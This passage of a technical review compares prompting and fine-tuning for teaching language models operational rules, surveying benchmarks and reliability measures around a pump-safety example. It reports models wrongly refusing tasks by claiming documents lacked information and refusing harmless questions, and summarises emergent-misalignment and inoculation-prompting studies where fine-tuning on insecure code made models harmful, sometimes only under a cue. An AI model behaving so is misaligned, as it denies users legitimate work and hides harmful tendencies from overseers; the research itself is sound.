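| Fine-tuned model without a translator for its inputs | 83.3% |
| No worked examples in the prompts | 50.0% |

The worked examples mattered far more than the fine-tuned model, but they guided every request, while the fine-tuned model handled only one kind of subtask. In the third row, the agent ran without the translator, a general model that rewrites each subtask in the form used in training. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model then made the agent less accurate than a general model without fine-tuning did. In a separate test on network editing alone, the translator raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 88%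 to 98%. A model trained on standard pump questions could lose accuracy in the same way when operators word their questions freely.

### New procedures in long documents

CL-bench supplies each task with the document needed to solve it, so a failed search cannot explain a model's errors. Of its 1,899 tasks, 471 are procedural, such as troubleshooting from a product manual or organising a workflow. The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved an average of 18.5% of these procedural tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.8%, and Doubao 1.6 did worst with 13.9%.

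Strict grading accounts for part of this, because an answer has to meet every criterion and the average procedural task has 20. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and human annotators found its judgments more than 90% accurate on a sample of 100 answers. That is good agreement, but with scores this low, even a small share of wrong judgments could noticeably change a model's result.

Of the failed answers, 55–66%, depending on the model, ignored something in the document, 60–66% used something in it wrongly, and 33–46% had formatting errors. One answer could have several of these faults. The better models ignored less of the document but misused what they read about as often as the others.

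In one task, an operator wants a drone to deliver hazardous goods in gusty wind and asks for a command that would bypass the safety checks. The drone system's manual contains no such command, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it. But its alternative plan did not complete the permitted procedure. It left out the compulsory request for airspace clearance and never filled in the drone's number or destination.

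GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of all tasks, fewer than the older GPT-5.1, which solved 23.7%. Giving GPT-5.1 more reasoning effort raised its average only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

### Requirements that the question leaves out

If models fail on long documents because they overlook the relevant passage, better retrieval should help. In July, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with twelve methods in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. Some methods retrieved or reorganised parts of the document, and others had the model criticise its answer or check it against a list. GPT-5.1 with the full document in its prompt solved 22.55% of the tasks, while the twelve methods scored between 19.0% and 23.3%.

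The comparison was less sensitive than the reported number of tasks suggests. The paper reports 1,899 tasks, but most of the percentages for the twelve methods match whole numbers out of 300. With a sample of that size, chance could easily move a score by two or three points. GraphRAG, which organises a document as a network of connected items before searching it, may be an exception to the general result. It scored 35.7% on procedural tasks, compared with 21.1% for the full document. That score would be about 25 of 70 tasks, and the result needs testing on the full set.

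Zhong and colleagues argue that models find the main content but miss local requirements, such as a prescribed warning label or order of steps. An operator's question rarely mentions these requirements. They classify 55.4% of the grading criteria as testing such requirements and 22.6% as testing content, with the rest unclear. A reader could trace 95.5% of the requirements to the task or its document, but could infer only 23.3% from the question alone.

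Their figures support a weaker version of this argument. Only 281 of GPT-5.1's roughly 1,470 failures missed a single criterion, and the average failed answer missed about five. This weakens their inference that most failures were near misses, which they base on the model meeting 76% of all criteria. The local requirements were not unusually hard either, since the scores for the eight types they list work out at about 77%, slightly above the average for all criteria. These requirements cause many failures mainly because there are so many of them.

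Listing the requirements helped. In the researchers' method, the model writes down what the document requires of an answer, drafts the answer, checks it against the list and repairs it, without ever seeing the grading criteria. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.55% to 28.14% overall and from 21.1% to 29.2% on procedural tasks. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gained five to six points. The gain disappeared when the researchers used the same amount of computation for general criticism instead. For the pump, the list would include the call to the supervisor during a filter change, even if the operator asked only how to slow the pump down.

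GPT-5.1's score of 28.14% is higher than any in the original study, but the model dates from 2025, so the score is poor evidence of how today's strongest models would do.

### Company procedures with tools

A standard operating procedure is an organisation's written sequence of steps for a recurring job. To follow one, an agent may have to look up a customer, calculate a risk score and choose an outcome. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, June 2025) contains 1,811 such tasks based on ten procedures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each procedure from a short description of the job and generated the data, the tools and their code. Human experts checked the results. The researchers then made some procedures harder by adding irrelevant text and tools that resembled the right ones.

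A function-calling agent, which calls the tools directly, completed 27% of the tasks correctly. A ReAct agent, which writes out its reasoning between calls, completed 48%. When there were many more tools than the job needed, the agents chose a wrong one nearly every time.

Those rates are now out of date. The latest version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) has 2,411 tasks in 12 fields. Claude 4 Opus had the highest average among the 11 models tested, with 68.2% as a function-calling agent and 72.4% as a ReAct agent. Newer models account for only part of the rise, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, from 2024, scored about 65% with both agents in this version. Changes to the agents or the tasks probably contributed as well.

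The 2026 paper describes the procedures as the work of human experts, with AI refining the text. But the ten original procedures have the same lengths, tool counts and task counts as in 2025, when the researchers said a language model had written them. The procedures may therefore be less like real company documents than the new description suggests.

For Claude 4 Opus, the success rate depended heavily on the procedure:

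| Procedure | Function-calling agent | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a patient | 92% | 100% |
| Inspecting an aircraft | 45% | 97% |
| Classifying dangerous goods | 73% | 83% |
| Detecting faked web traffic | 79% | 60% |
| Checking a business customer | 43% | 31% |
| Flagging harmful content | 36% | 27% |

The aircraft result shows how much the surrounding software can matter, since the model and the procedure were the same in both columns. The ReAct agent could also take up to 15 rounds per task and the function-calling agent only 10, so written reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Both agents marked almost every task as complete, including the roughly 70% of content-flagging tasks that the ReAct agent got wrong, so counting completed tasks would not have revealed these errors.

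Unneeded tools still lowered performance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 20.8% of the video-annotation tasks with 26 tools available, and 37% when the researchers removed the 20 it did not need. More complicated rules had less effect on success. Claude 4 Opus did about equally well on a simple and a complex version of a fraud procedure, but took 34–52% longer on the complex one.

All of these tools returned stored results. A real pump's control system can also respond late, report an error or change state while the agent decides what to do.

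### Trials of written skills

A company can also write its procedures as skills for agents to load. *SkillsBench* (2026) ran the same 87 tasks with and without skills that people had selected. The skills raised the success rate in all 18 configurations, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, with an average of 16.6. Short procedural skills worked better than exhaustive documentation, so a plant might get better results by giving an agent the pump procedure instead of the whole manual.

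Skills can also make up for a weaker model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites early results from this benchmark in which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 27.7% of the tasks with skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 solved 22.0% without them. Part of the gain may come from scripts in the skills, which the agent only has to run.

Skills do not always help. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that gains were limited on SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark of software projects, and that some skills made results worse because they conflicted with the project. A general skill for slowing pumps could likewise make results worse at a plant with its own exception for filter changes.

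A trial that hands the agent the right skill also leaves out the problem of finding it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) measured how often a small search model ranked the right skill first, using only the skills' descriptions:

| Skills to choose from | Others unrelated | Others similar |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.7% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 95.5% | 60.2% |
| 100 | 84.1% | 53.4% |

With 100 similar skills, the right one was among the top five 78.4% of the time, so an agent that read all five would have a better chance of finding it. A plant with a separate procedure for each pump has this kind of library. *SkillBuffBench* (November 2026) compares skills that people choose with skills that the agent chooses from a library. It has only four tasks, with three runs of each, so it can detect only large differences.

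### Comparisons that are still missing

The direct comparisons differ in what they gave each method:

| Study | Knowledge in the prompt | Knowledge in training | Model that researchers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Worked examples, or guidelines and sample code | 12,000 examples | Qwen3-30B |
| Chehade and Zhu | No worked examples | Part of a set of 200 scenarios | GPT-4.1 mini |
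| *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* | A few examples | A large set of examples | Models including Llama 8B |
| Yang and colleagues | Examples of plans | 1,680 examples of a different subtask | Qwen3-8B |

None of these studies gave the two methods the same information, and none used a current frontier model. CL-bench, SOP-Bench and the skill trials did not test fine-tuned models, so they provide no evidence about fine-tuning. In technical support, Rakotonirina and colleagues came closest to a matched test. On IBM's support notes, fine-tuning with LoRA worked about as well as giving the model the full document, provided the right document was already known.

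Researchers could use Shen and colleagues' benchmark for a better test by giving one model the experts' guidelines and sample code in its prompt, training a copy of it on examples made from the same material, and testing both on the same requests. Each method would have to answer about 100 independent cases, roughly four times as many as level 4 contains, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one between 11.5% and 26.9%.

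Running that test on a current frontier model is harder, because outside researchers can mostly fine-tune only models whose weights they can download. In practice, many plants therefore have to choose between a stronger model they can only prompt and a weaker one they can also train. Shen and colleagues' results allow a small comparison of these options. The tuned Qwen3 solved ten of the 30 level 2 cases and GPT-5.2 with the richer prompt solved eight, while at level 4 GPT-5.2 solved seven cases and Qwen3 solved three.

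## How injected knowledge is misapplied

A success rate shows how often a model fails, but an engineer who wants to fix the failures has to know what went wrong. A model with the pump rule in its prompt or its weights can misapply it in at least five ways:

| Error | Situation | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not used | Filter change under way, 7 bar | Open the bypass, then reduce speed |
| Rule used outside its scope | Filter change finished yesterday, 7 bar | Call the supervisor and keep the bypass closed |
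| Prior knowledge overrides the rule | Normal running, 7 bar | Reduce speed first, because that is the usual order elsewhere |
| Rule mixed with another | Normal running, 7 bar | Reduce speed first, because a neighbouring pump has a limit of 8 bar |
| Step left out | Filter change under way, 7 bar | Keep the bypass closed, but don't call the supervisor |

Different errors can produce the same answer. If a model wrongly reduces speed first at 7 bar, the engineer can distinguish between two possible causes by asking about 9 bar. A model using the neighbouring pump's limit will open the bypass first, while a model following the usual order will still reduce speed first.

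As described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro left out the compulsory airspace request in the drone task, agents in SOP-Bench chose tools that resembled the right ones, and merging LoRA updates mixed the contents of unrelated documents. Dou and colleagues also describe models that refused a task, typically claiming the document lacked the necessary information, although every document contained it. Refusals made up at most 3.3% of any model's failures. All the models solved fewer tasks as the input got longer, and the paper's case studies suggest they overlooked more of the stated requirements.

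### Prompts that contradict earlier training

In shogi, a Japanese game related to chess, a player may not place a captured pawn in a column that already contains one of the player's own unpromoted pawns. One task in *MMCL-Bench* (2026) changes this rule to allow two such pawns in a column but not three. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning mode on, applied the standard rule and declared a legal move illegal. In another task from the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 worked out a factory's colour-sorting rule from one normal and one abnormal set of images, and noticed a red piece entering the blue output area. A likely reason for the difference is that no well-known rule conflicted with the factory's rule.

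Fu and colleagues measured the effect of such conflicts by giving their two image-and-text models a document that contained the correct answer. InternVL2.5-8B answered 67% of the questions correctly when the document contradicted what it had learned, and 76% when the facts were simply new. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69% and 79%. But the models gave the old answer in only 5.0–6.5% of cases, at most a fifth of their errors on the contradicted facts. The two sets of questions also covered different subjects, so conflict may explain only part of the gap.

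Fine-tuning on the contradicted facts removed the old answers about as well as the document did, but was much worse at supplying the new ones. After full fine-tuning or LoRA, the models gave the new answer in 30–38% of cases and the old one in 6–8%, so more than half of the answers were neither. An engineer who checked only that a retrained model no longer answered "6 bar" would miss most of these failures.

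Results differ widely on how often models ignore a document that contradicts their training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how researchers set up the conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that seven models kept to their training about 47% of the time. In later work, models followed a contradictory document when it was the only evidence in the prompt, but resisted it if they had first seen evidence for their original answer. The right behaviour also depends on the task, since a user may want an answer from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

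These results suggest removing the old manual from the prompt when a plant lowers the pump's limit from 6 to 5 bar. If engineers have trained the model on the old limit, leaving the manual in would give it the kind of supporting evidence that made models resist a correction. Stating that the new notice takes priority would also help.

Stating a changed rule helps, but does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *MatheMagic* (2025) altered the rules of mathematics and tested models on problems where the usual answer was wrong. With the new rule written out and no examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% and GPT-5 83.7%. With 512 examples and no written rule, GPT-4o-mini scored 47.3% and GPT-5 87.7%. The examples had some effect, since the models behaved differently when the examples followed no consistent rule. The paper attributes the failures when models had only examples mainly to difficulty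 in working out the rule.

### Copying the closest example

A model may copy the most similar example even when the prompt contains enough information to work out the right answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested this with invented words. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows that one big "zud" is "zud-or-um", and the model has to give the form for many big "wugs". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example would answer "wug-or-um".

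The researchers compared the probabilities of the correct answer, $p_r$, and the copied one, $p_c$:

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}$$

Six of the 17 models had a value of at least 0.7, and eight had at most 0.3. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia with 12 billion parameters copied, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion applied the definitions.

When the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of "many" with that of "one", or the reverse, its answer changed to match, provided that the prompt had already shown that combination of endings. The models that copied had therefore not simply misread the question. The Pythia models rarely produced a combination that the prompt had not shown. To discourage copying in a small model, the researchers trained the attention heads most responsible for it to stop attending to the closest example's ending, but the model still never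 wrote the correct form. Training on documents that defined endings and then required the model to use them did teach a model to combine them.

Suppose the pump prompt contains the written rule and solved cases for normal running at 7 bar and 4 bar, and for a filter change at 4 bar. The new case is a filter change at 7 bar. A model that copies the solved 7 bar case will open the bypass, the one action the rule forbids. The comparison with the two endings is imperfect, because the endings combine, whereas the filter exception replaces the pressure rule. But it is still a good reason to include the dangerous combination among the examples.

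Liu's experiments with eight identical answers show an extreme form of copying. Liu reports that a gap of 40 percentage points remained after calibration, a standard correction for a model's general preference for certain answers.

Models can also find a rule that fits every example by coincidence. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a visual puzzle in which the solver should use a grey shape as a template. OpenAI's o3's rule was to delete the most frequent colour, which happened to be grey in every example. If all of a plant's high-pressure cases came from the night shift, a model could similarly learn to open the bypass first at night.

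Good results on cases that resemble the examples are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), some models scored close to zero on identifying the rule but still completed many tasks, and they completed more than people who understood the rule similarly poorly. According to the paper, this is consistent with copying from the prompt.

### Missed and misplaced exceptions

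*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply written rules with exceptions. Each of the 1,000 cases contains a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and the model has to list every rule the chatbot broke. In the basic version, policies average 16.1 rules, each of which applies independently. A harder version adds exceptions that can cancel a rule and conditions that can make one stricter, which brings the average to 28.7 rules. GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of the basic cases and 35.3% of the harder ones.

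A longer list of rules is harder to get completely right, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that exceptions are hard. As with the steps of a long procedure, each added rule is another chance of error. If GPT-5.5's errors are independent, its score of 54.0% with 16.1 rules implies that it judges each rule correctly about 96.2% of the time. At that rate it would score 33% with 28.7 rules, slightly below its actual score, so the longer list could account for the whole drop. Grok 4.3 fell from 52.7% to 19.3%, well below the 32% that length alone would predict. The types of error are better evidence that exceptions are hard, since exceptions made up only 19% of the rules in the harder version but were the largest source of errors for most models.

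The models often applied an exception when its condition was not met, because a phrase in the conversation resembled that condition. In the pump example, a model might call the supervisor unnecessarily after reading "No filter change is planned today", because the message contains the words "filter change". GPT-5.5 made similar mistakes with ordinary rules. For example, it treated claims that the chatbot had only quoted or denied as the chatbot's own.

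*ContextAdapt* (2026) found fewer errors, in different proportions. Models missed a documented professional exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly applied one in 1.3%. These figures concern single exceptions, so they are more comparable to the error rate of about 3.8% per rule implied for GPT-5.5 than to its 64.7% failure rate on whole lists. A long policy may also contain more phrases that a model can mistake for an exception's condition.

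The two kinds of error have different consequences for a plant. Suppose again that one slowdown in a hundred happens during a filter change, and that the ContextAdapt rates hold. The model would make about 13 needless calls to the supervisor in every 1,000 slowdowns. It would miss the exception only about once in every 2,900 slowdowns, but that could open the bypass during a filter change.

Checking one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, raised GPT-5.5's score on the harder cases from 35.3% to 51.5%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a smaller model built for checking policies, improved from 2.0% to 42.3%. But GPT-5.5's score on the basic cases fell from 54.0% to 47.8%. The method also needs a separate query for every rule. The gains on the harder cases suggest that exceptions are better placed next to the rules they change than in another chapter.

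More reasoning effort also helped GPT-5.5 with written exceptions, but reasoning may not help when a model has to infer an exception from examples. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on games with hidden rules. Most identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. These are old models, but the result is another reason to state the filter exception in words.

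### New facts and wrong answers about old ones

Fine-tuning can cause errors on questions that the training data did not cover. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether new facts cause these errors. In this research, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model could previously answer correctly.

They first sorted questions by how well Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. The model answered each question using ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, it answered once at temperature 0 and 16 times with some randomness, making 170 answers per question.

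| Category | Correct at temperature 0 | Correct with randomness | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never | At least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | Never | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. It usually did best after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly dropped from 95.6% at the best stopping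 point to 55.8%.

A simple equation fitted the results for all the mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

N is the number of training examples, and the other two numbers are how many known and unknown examples the model has learned. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Observed accuracy for that mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on seven types of question absent from the training data.

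Another remedy was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. A plant might well accept that trade-off for general questions, but the remedy would not help with the pump rule, which the plant wants the model to learn.

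Later work confirmed the damage but complicated the advice to stop early. *How do language models learn facts?* trained a model with only 44 million weights from scratch on invented biographies. When the model was then trained on new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, so stopping at that point would have kept the damage and gained little. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network with no attention showed the same collapse, so the paper places the damage mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Even during the original training, as soon as the model learned facts about people in its dataset, it began making confident, wrong predictions about people it had never encountered.

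In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment with newer models and a clearer control. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the unknown facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning in general.

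Kaplan and colleagues offer a different explanation from Gekhman and colleagues, who had suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer without knowing. To test that suggestion, Kaplan and colleagues assigned invented places to real countries, giving some places city-like names, such as Bergadena, and others random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the suggestion were right, a habit of guessing should have developed in both cases. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names and by no more than 4 with the codes.

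They attribute the difference to overlap between internal representations, the same quantity that carried the pump's training step from 7.2 to 4.5 bar. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. A plant's valve codes may resemble few public names, so training on them might do little harm to general knowledge. But the codes resemble each other, so a new rule for valve BV-13 could disturb the one for BV-12, which would be a case of mixing two rules.

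Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model for departing from the predictions of a copy saved early in training. The model still learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty. LoRA often does less damage to general skills than full fine-tuning, but it did not work nearly as well here. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

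### Effects outside the subject

Narrow training can also change what a model tends to talk about. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, trained Llama 2 on 18 medical textbooks. Afterwards, the model was more likely to complete "The text is about" with a medical topic, and it was worse at predicting the first few words of ordinary web pages. If c is the subject that all the training texts share, the log-probability of a text x splits into two parts:

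$$\log p(x) = \log p(x \mid c) + \log p(c)$$

A model trained on medical textbooks can fit them better by learning their contents or by coming to expect medicine everywhere. Researchers put the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook" before each training text and left it out of the loss. Because the sentence already gave the subject, the model had little reason to expect medicine elsewhere, and it still learned the contents. Even a random code worked as a prefix, because the model learned to associate it with medicine. An industrial plant could try the same method by putting a fixed sentence before each extract from its pump manuals.

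The change can affect a model's conduct as well as its choice of topic. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models, most noticeably GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then began to give toxic or otherwise harmful answers to general questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In control experiments, neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect, so it depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

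Training on the educational version still changed the models. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the unmodified data. They behaved normally on general questions under the default prompt, but occasionally gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. The original model did not do this with the same prompt. The educational framing may work like the medical prefix, tying the unwanted tendency to a context without removing it.

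Worked examples in a prompt can have a similar effect in some models. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the effect depends on the model, the content and how the prompt presents the examples. Broad misalignment increased when the prompt presented harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but presenting harmful material as evidence to consult was not enough to cause it. If a plant's logs contain unsafe shortcuts, labelling them as records would be safer than formatting them as the model's own earlier replies.

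### Finding and repairing a fault

An engineer who reads a prompt can see an outdated limit, examples that all have the same answer, or a missing exception, and can correct the text in minutes. But reading can still miss faults. Suppose a program applies the first matching line of the pump rule, and the lines cover pressures above 6 bar, all other pressures, and filter changes, in that order. The first two lines match every case, so the program never reaches the exception for filter changes. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) tested whether models could find an unreachable rule when they reviewed code and prompts. With 64 rules, they found it in only two or three of ten cases. Automatic checks of formally written rules found every structural fault that the researchers had planted.

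Developers can repair a fault in the weights only after a test reveals it, and a test can easily miss one. In the educational code experiment, anyone who used only the default prompt would have concluded that the models were normal. Repairing a fault may require new training data and another training run, followed by tests for damage to other facts.

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid that work by changing a few weights or adding a separate memory for particular facts. It performed poorly in tests by Fu and colleagues. The GRACE method produced the corrected answer less than 1% of the time, and WISE about 6%. The old answer still appeared in 30–46% of cases. With the right document in the prompt, the same models gave the corrected answer in 67–69% of cases. Adding a correction to the prompt is therefore a better temporary repair, though still unreliable.

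One objection to relying on a readable prompt is that the text does not show which part of it the model used. Yang and colleagues' experiment with invented words supports this. They gave different models the same kind of prompt and blocked attention from the answer position to chosen parts of it. Blocking the ending in the closest example reversed the preference of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, while blocking the requested value, such as "many", reversed that of Qwen3-8B.

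Looking inside the model does not easily settle the matter either. In the same study, how strongly a model attended to each part of the prompt was a poor guide to what controlled its answer. Switching off the five attention heads that most favoured copying had much less effect than blocking the text itself. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour stored knowledge can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

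A readable prompt makes it easy to test which parts affect the answer. When Yang and colleagues deleted the closest example, the copied answer became less likely, while deleting unrelated lines had little effect. An engineer can run a similar test without access to the weights. If changing the written limit from 6 to 5 bar does not change the answer at 5.5 bar over several runs, the model is probably not using the line stating the limit. To test whether a fine-tuned model depends on a particular training pair, the engineer would have to retrain it without that pair.

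## How to measure reliability, and what is known about it

Suppose a model gives the right action in 90% of pump cases. It may fail at random one time in ten, or it may fail on every filter change and a few other situations and never otherwise. The plant could work around predictable failures by keeping the model away from those situations, but it could not do that with random ones. To tell the two apart, an engineer has to measure more than average accuracy:

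| Property | What it means for the pump rule |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | The share of cases with the right action, on one try each |
| Consistency over repeated runs | The right action every time for the same prompt |
| Robustness to rewording | The right action however the operator describes the situation |
| Calibration | Of the answers that the model gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right |
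| Abstention | No invented action when the rule does not cover the case |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar list from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and adds the severity of failures. Severity matters because an average gives a needless call to the supervisor the same weight as an open bypass during a filter change.

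### Average success and repeated success

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model handles case i correctly in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of k successes in k runs, averaged over N cases, is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

Three models with the same average can differ greatly on this measure:

| How the model behaves | Average | Eight successes in a row |
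|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every case | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the cases, and 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on nine cases in ten, and always fails on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The last model is the most predictable, but it would be the worst choice if the cases it fails are the filter changes. The same multiplication applies to long procedures. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps correctly 67% of the time.

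Nobody knows $p_i$, so researchers run each case n times and count the successes, c. They usually estimate the chance of k successes in a row as the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If five of six runs succeed, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimated chance of four in a row is 33%.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing tasks, gives results for eight runs:

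| Model | One run | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |

Claude Opus 5.5 must handle some tasks much more dependably than others, because if every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only 5% of them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same average but different eight-run scores. GLM-5.2 has a much lower average than GPT-6 Astra but a slightly higher eight-run score.

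After a model succeeds on a case once, dividing the second column by the first gives the chance that its next seven runs also succeed. This is about 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 30% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Consistency on simple questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Within a family the task stays the same, but the names, the order of clauses or the layout may change, and sometimes the answer does too. The researchers ran every question six times. From those runs they estimated how often a model would get all 16 tries right, with four tries at each question in a family:

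| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries had to succeed. About four points of Opus 5.5's shortfall came from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures because the questions are harmless.

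Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall in these scores came from questions that a model never got right in six runs, and half from answers that varied between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra usually fails the same questions every time. It would get a single question right four times out of four in 97.5% of cases, almost the same as its score on one try, so it loses points on families mainly because it has to get four different questions right. Repeating one question would therefore miss much of the problem. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions produced 11 wrong answers in total.

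The test does not measure injected knowledge, because each question can be answered without a private rule or document. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. Mistakes in reading pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models got all 16 tries right in 83–97% of the families without pictures, which are closer to the pump rule.

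### Repeated runs under written policies

The all-runs measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in one run but on only 25% in all eight runs.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark in the same series, comes much closer to testing injected operational knowledge. It has 97 tasks set in an invented bank whose rules, products and procedures fill 698 documents. The average task requires 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the agent passes only if the bank's database ends up in the right state. In one task, a customer has a disputed payment and wants a higher credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to settle the dispute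 first, even if the customer mentions the credit limit first.

| Model and source of the documents | One run | All four runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, searching for them | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, searching for them | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with the needed ones in its prompt | 39.7% | 26.8% |

The GPT-5.5 result, from May 2026, and the four-run figure for GPT-5.2 come from *τ-knowledge*, a post by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark. According to the post, the four-run score more than doubled. But GPT-5.2 had reached 13.4% with a different search method, and the improvement over that score is about half. Average scores have since risen further. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, but gives no figures for repeated runs.

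Claude Opus 4.5 failed most tasks even with the right documents in its prompt, so finding them is only part of the difficulty. After one success, its chance of three more was about 68%. These results are the best evidence here on how consistently a prompted model applies a written policy, although the model is no longer current.

Newer models show similar drops on other tests when they must succeed in every run. *BizAgentBench* (2026) requires an agent to reach the goal, follow the prescribed process and respect protected data or actions. GPT-6 Sol met all three requirements in 61.3% of runs, but did so in all three runs on only 40.0% of tasks. On the everyday tasks of *ShellBench* (2026), run with the agent software Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2's score fell from 63.0% for success in one run to 44.7% for success in all three, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fell from 56.6% to 42.3%.

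Errors in the test can also cause repeated failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys in the remaining 24. None of these figures come from a model fine-tuned on the policies, so they cannot show whether fine-tuning makes a model more consistent than prompting does.

### Wording, order and choice of examples

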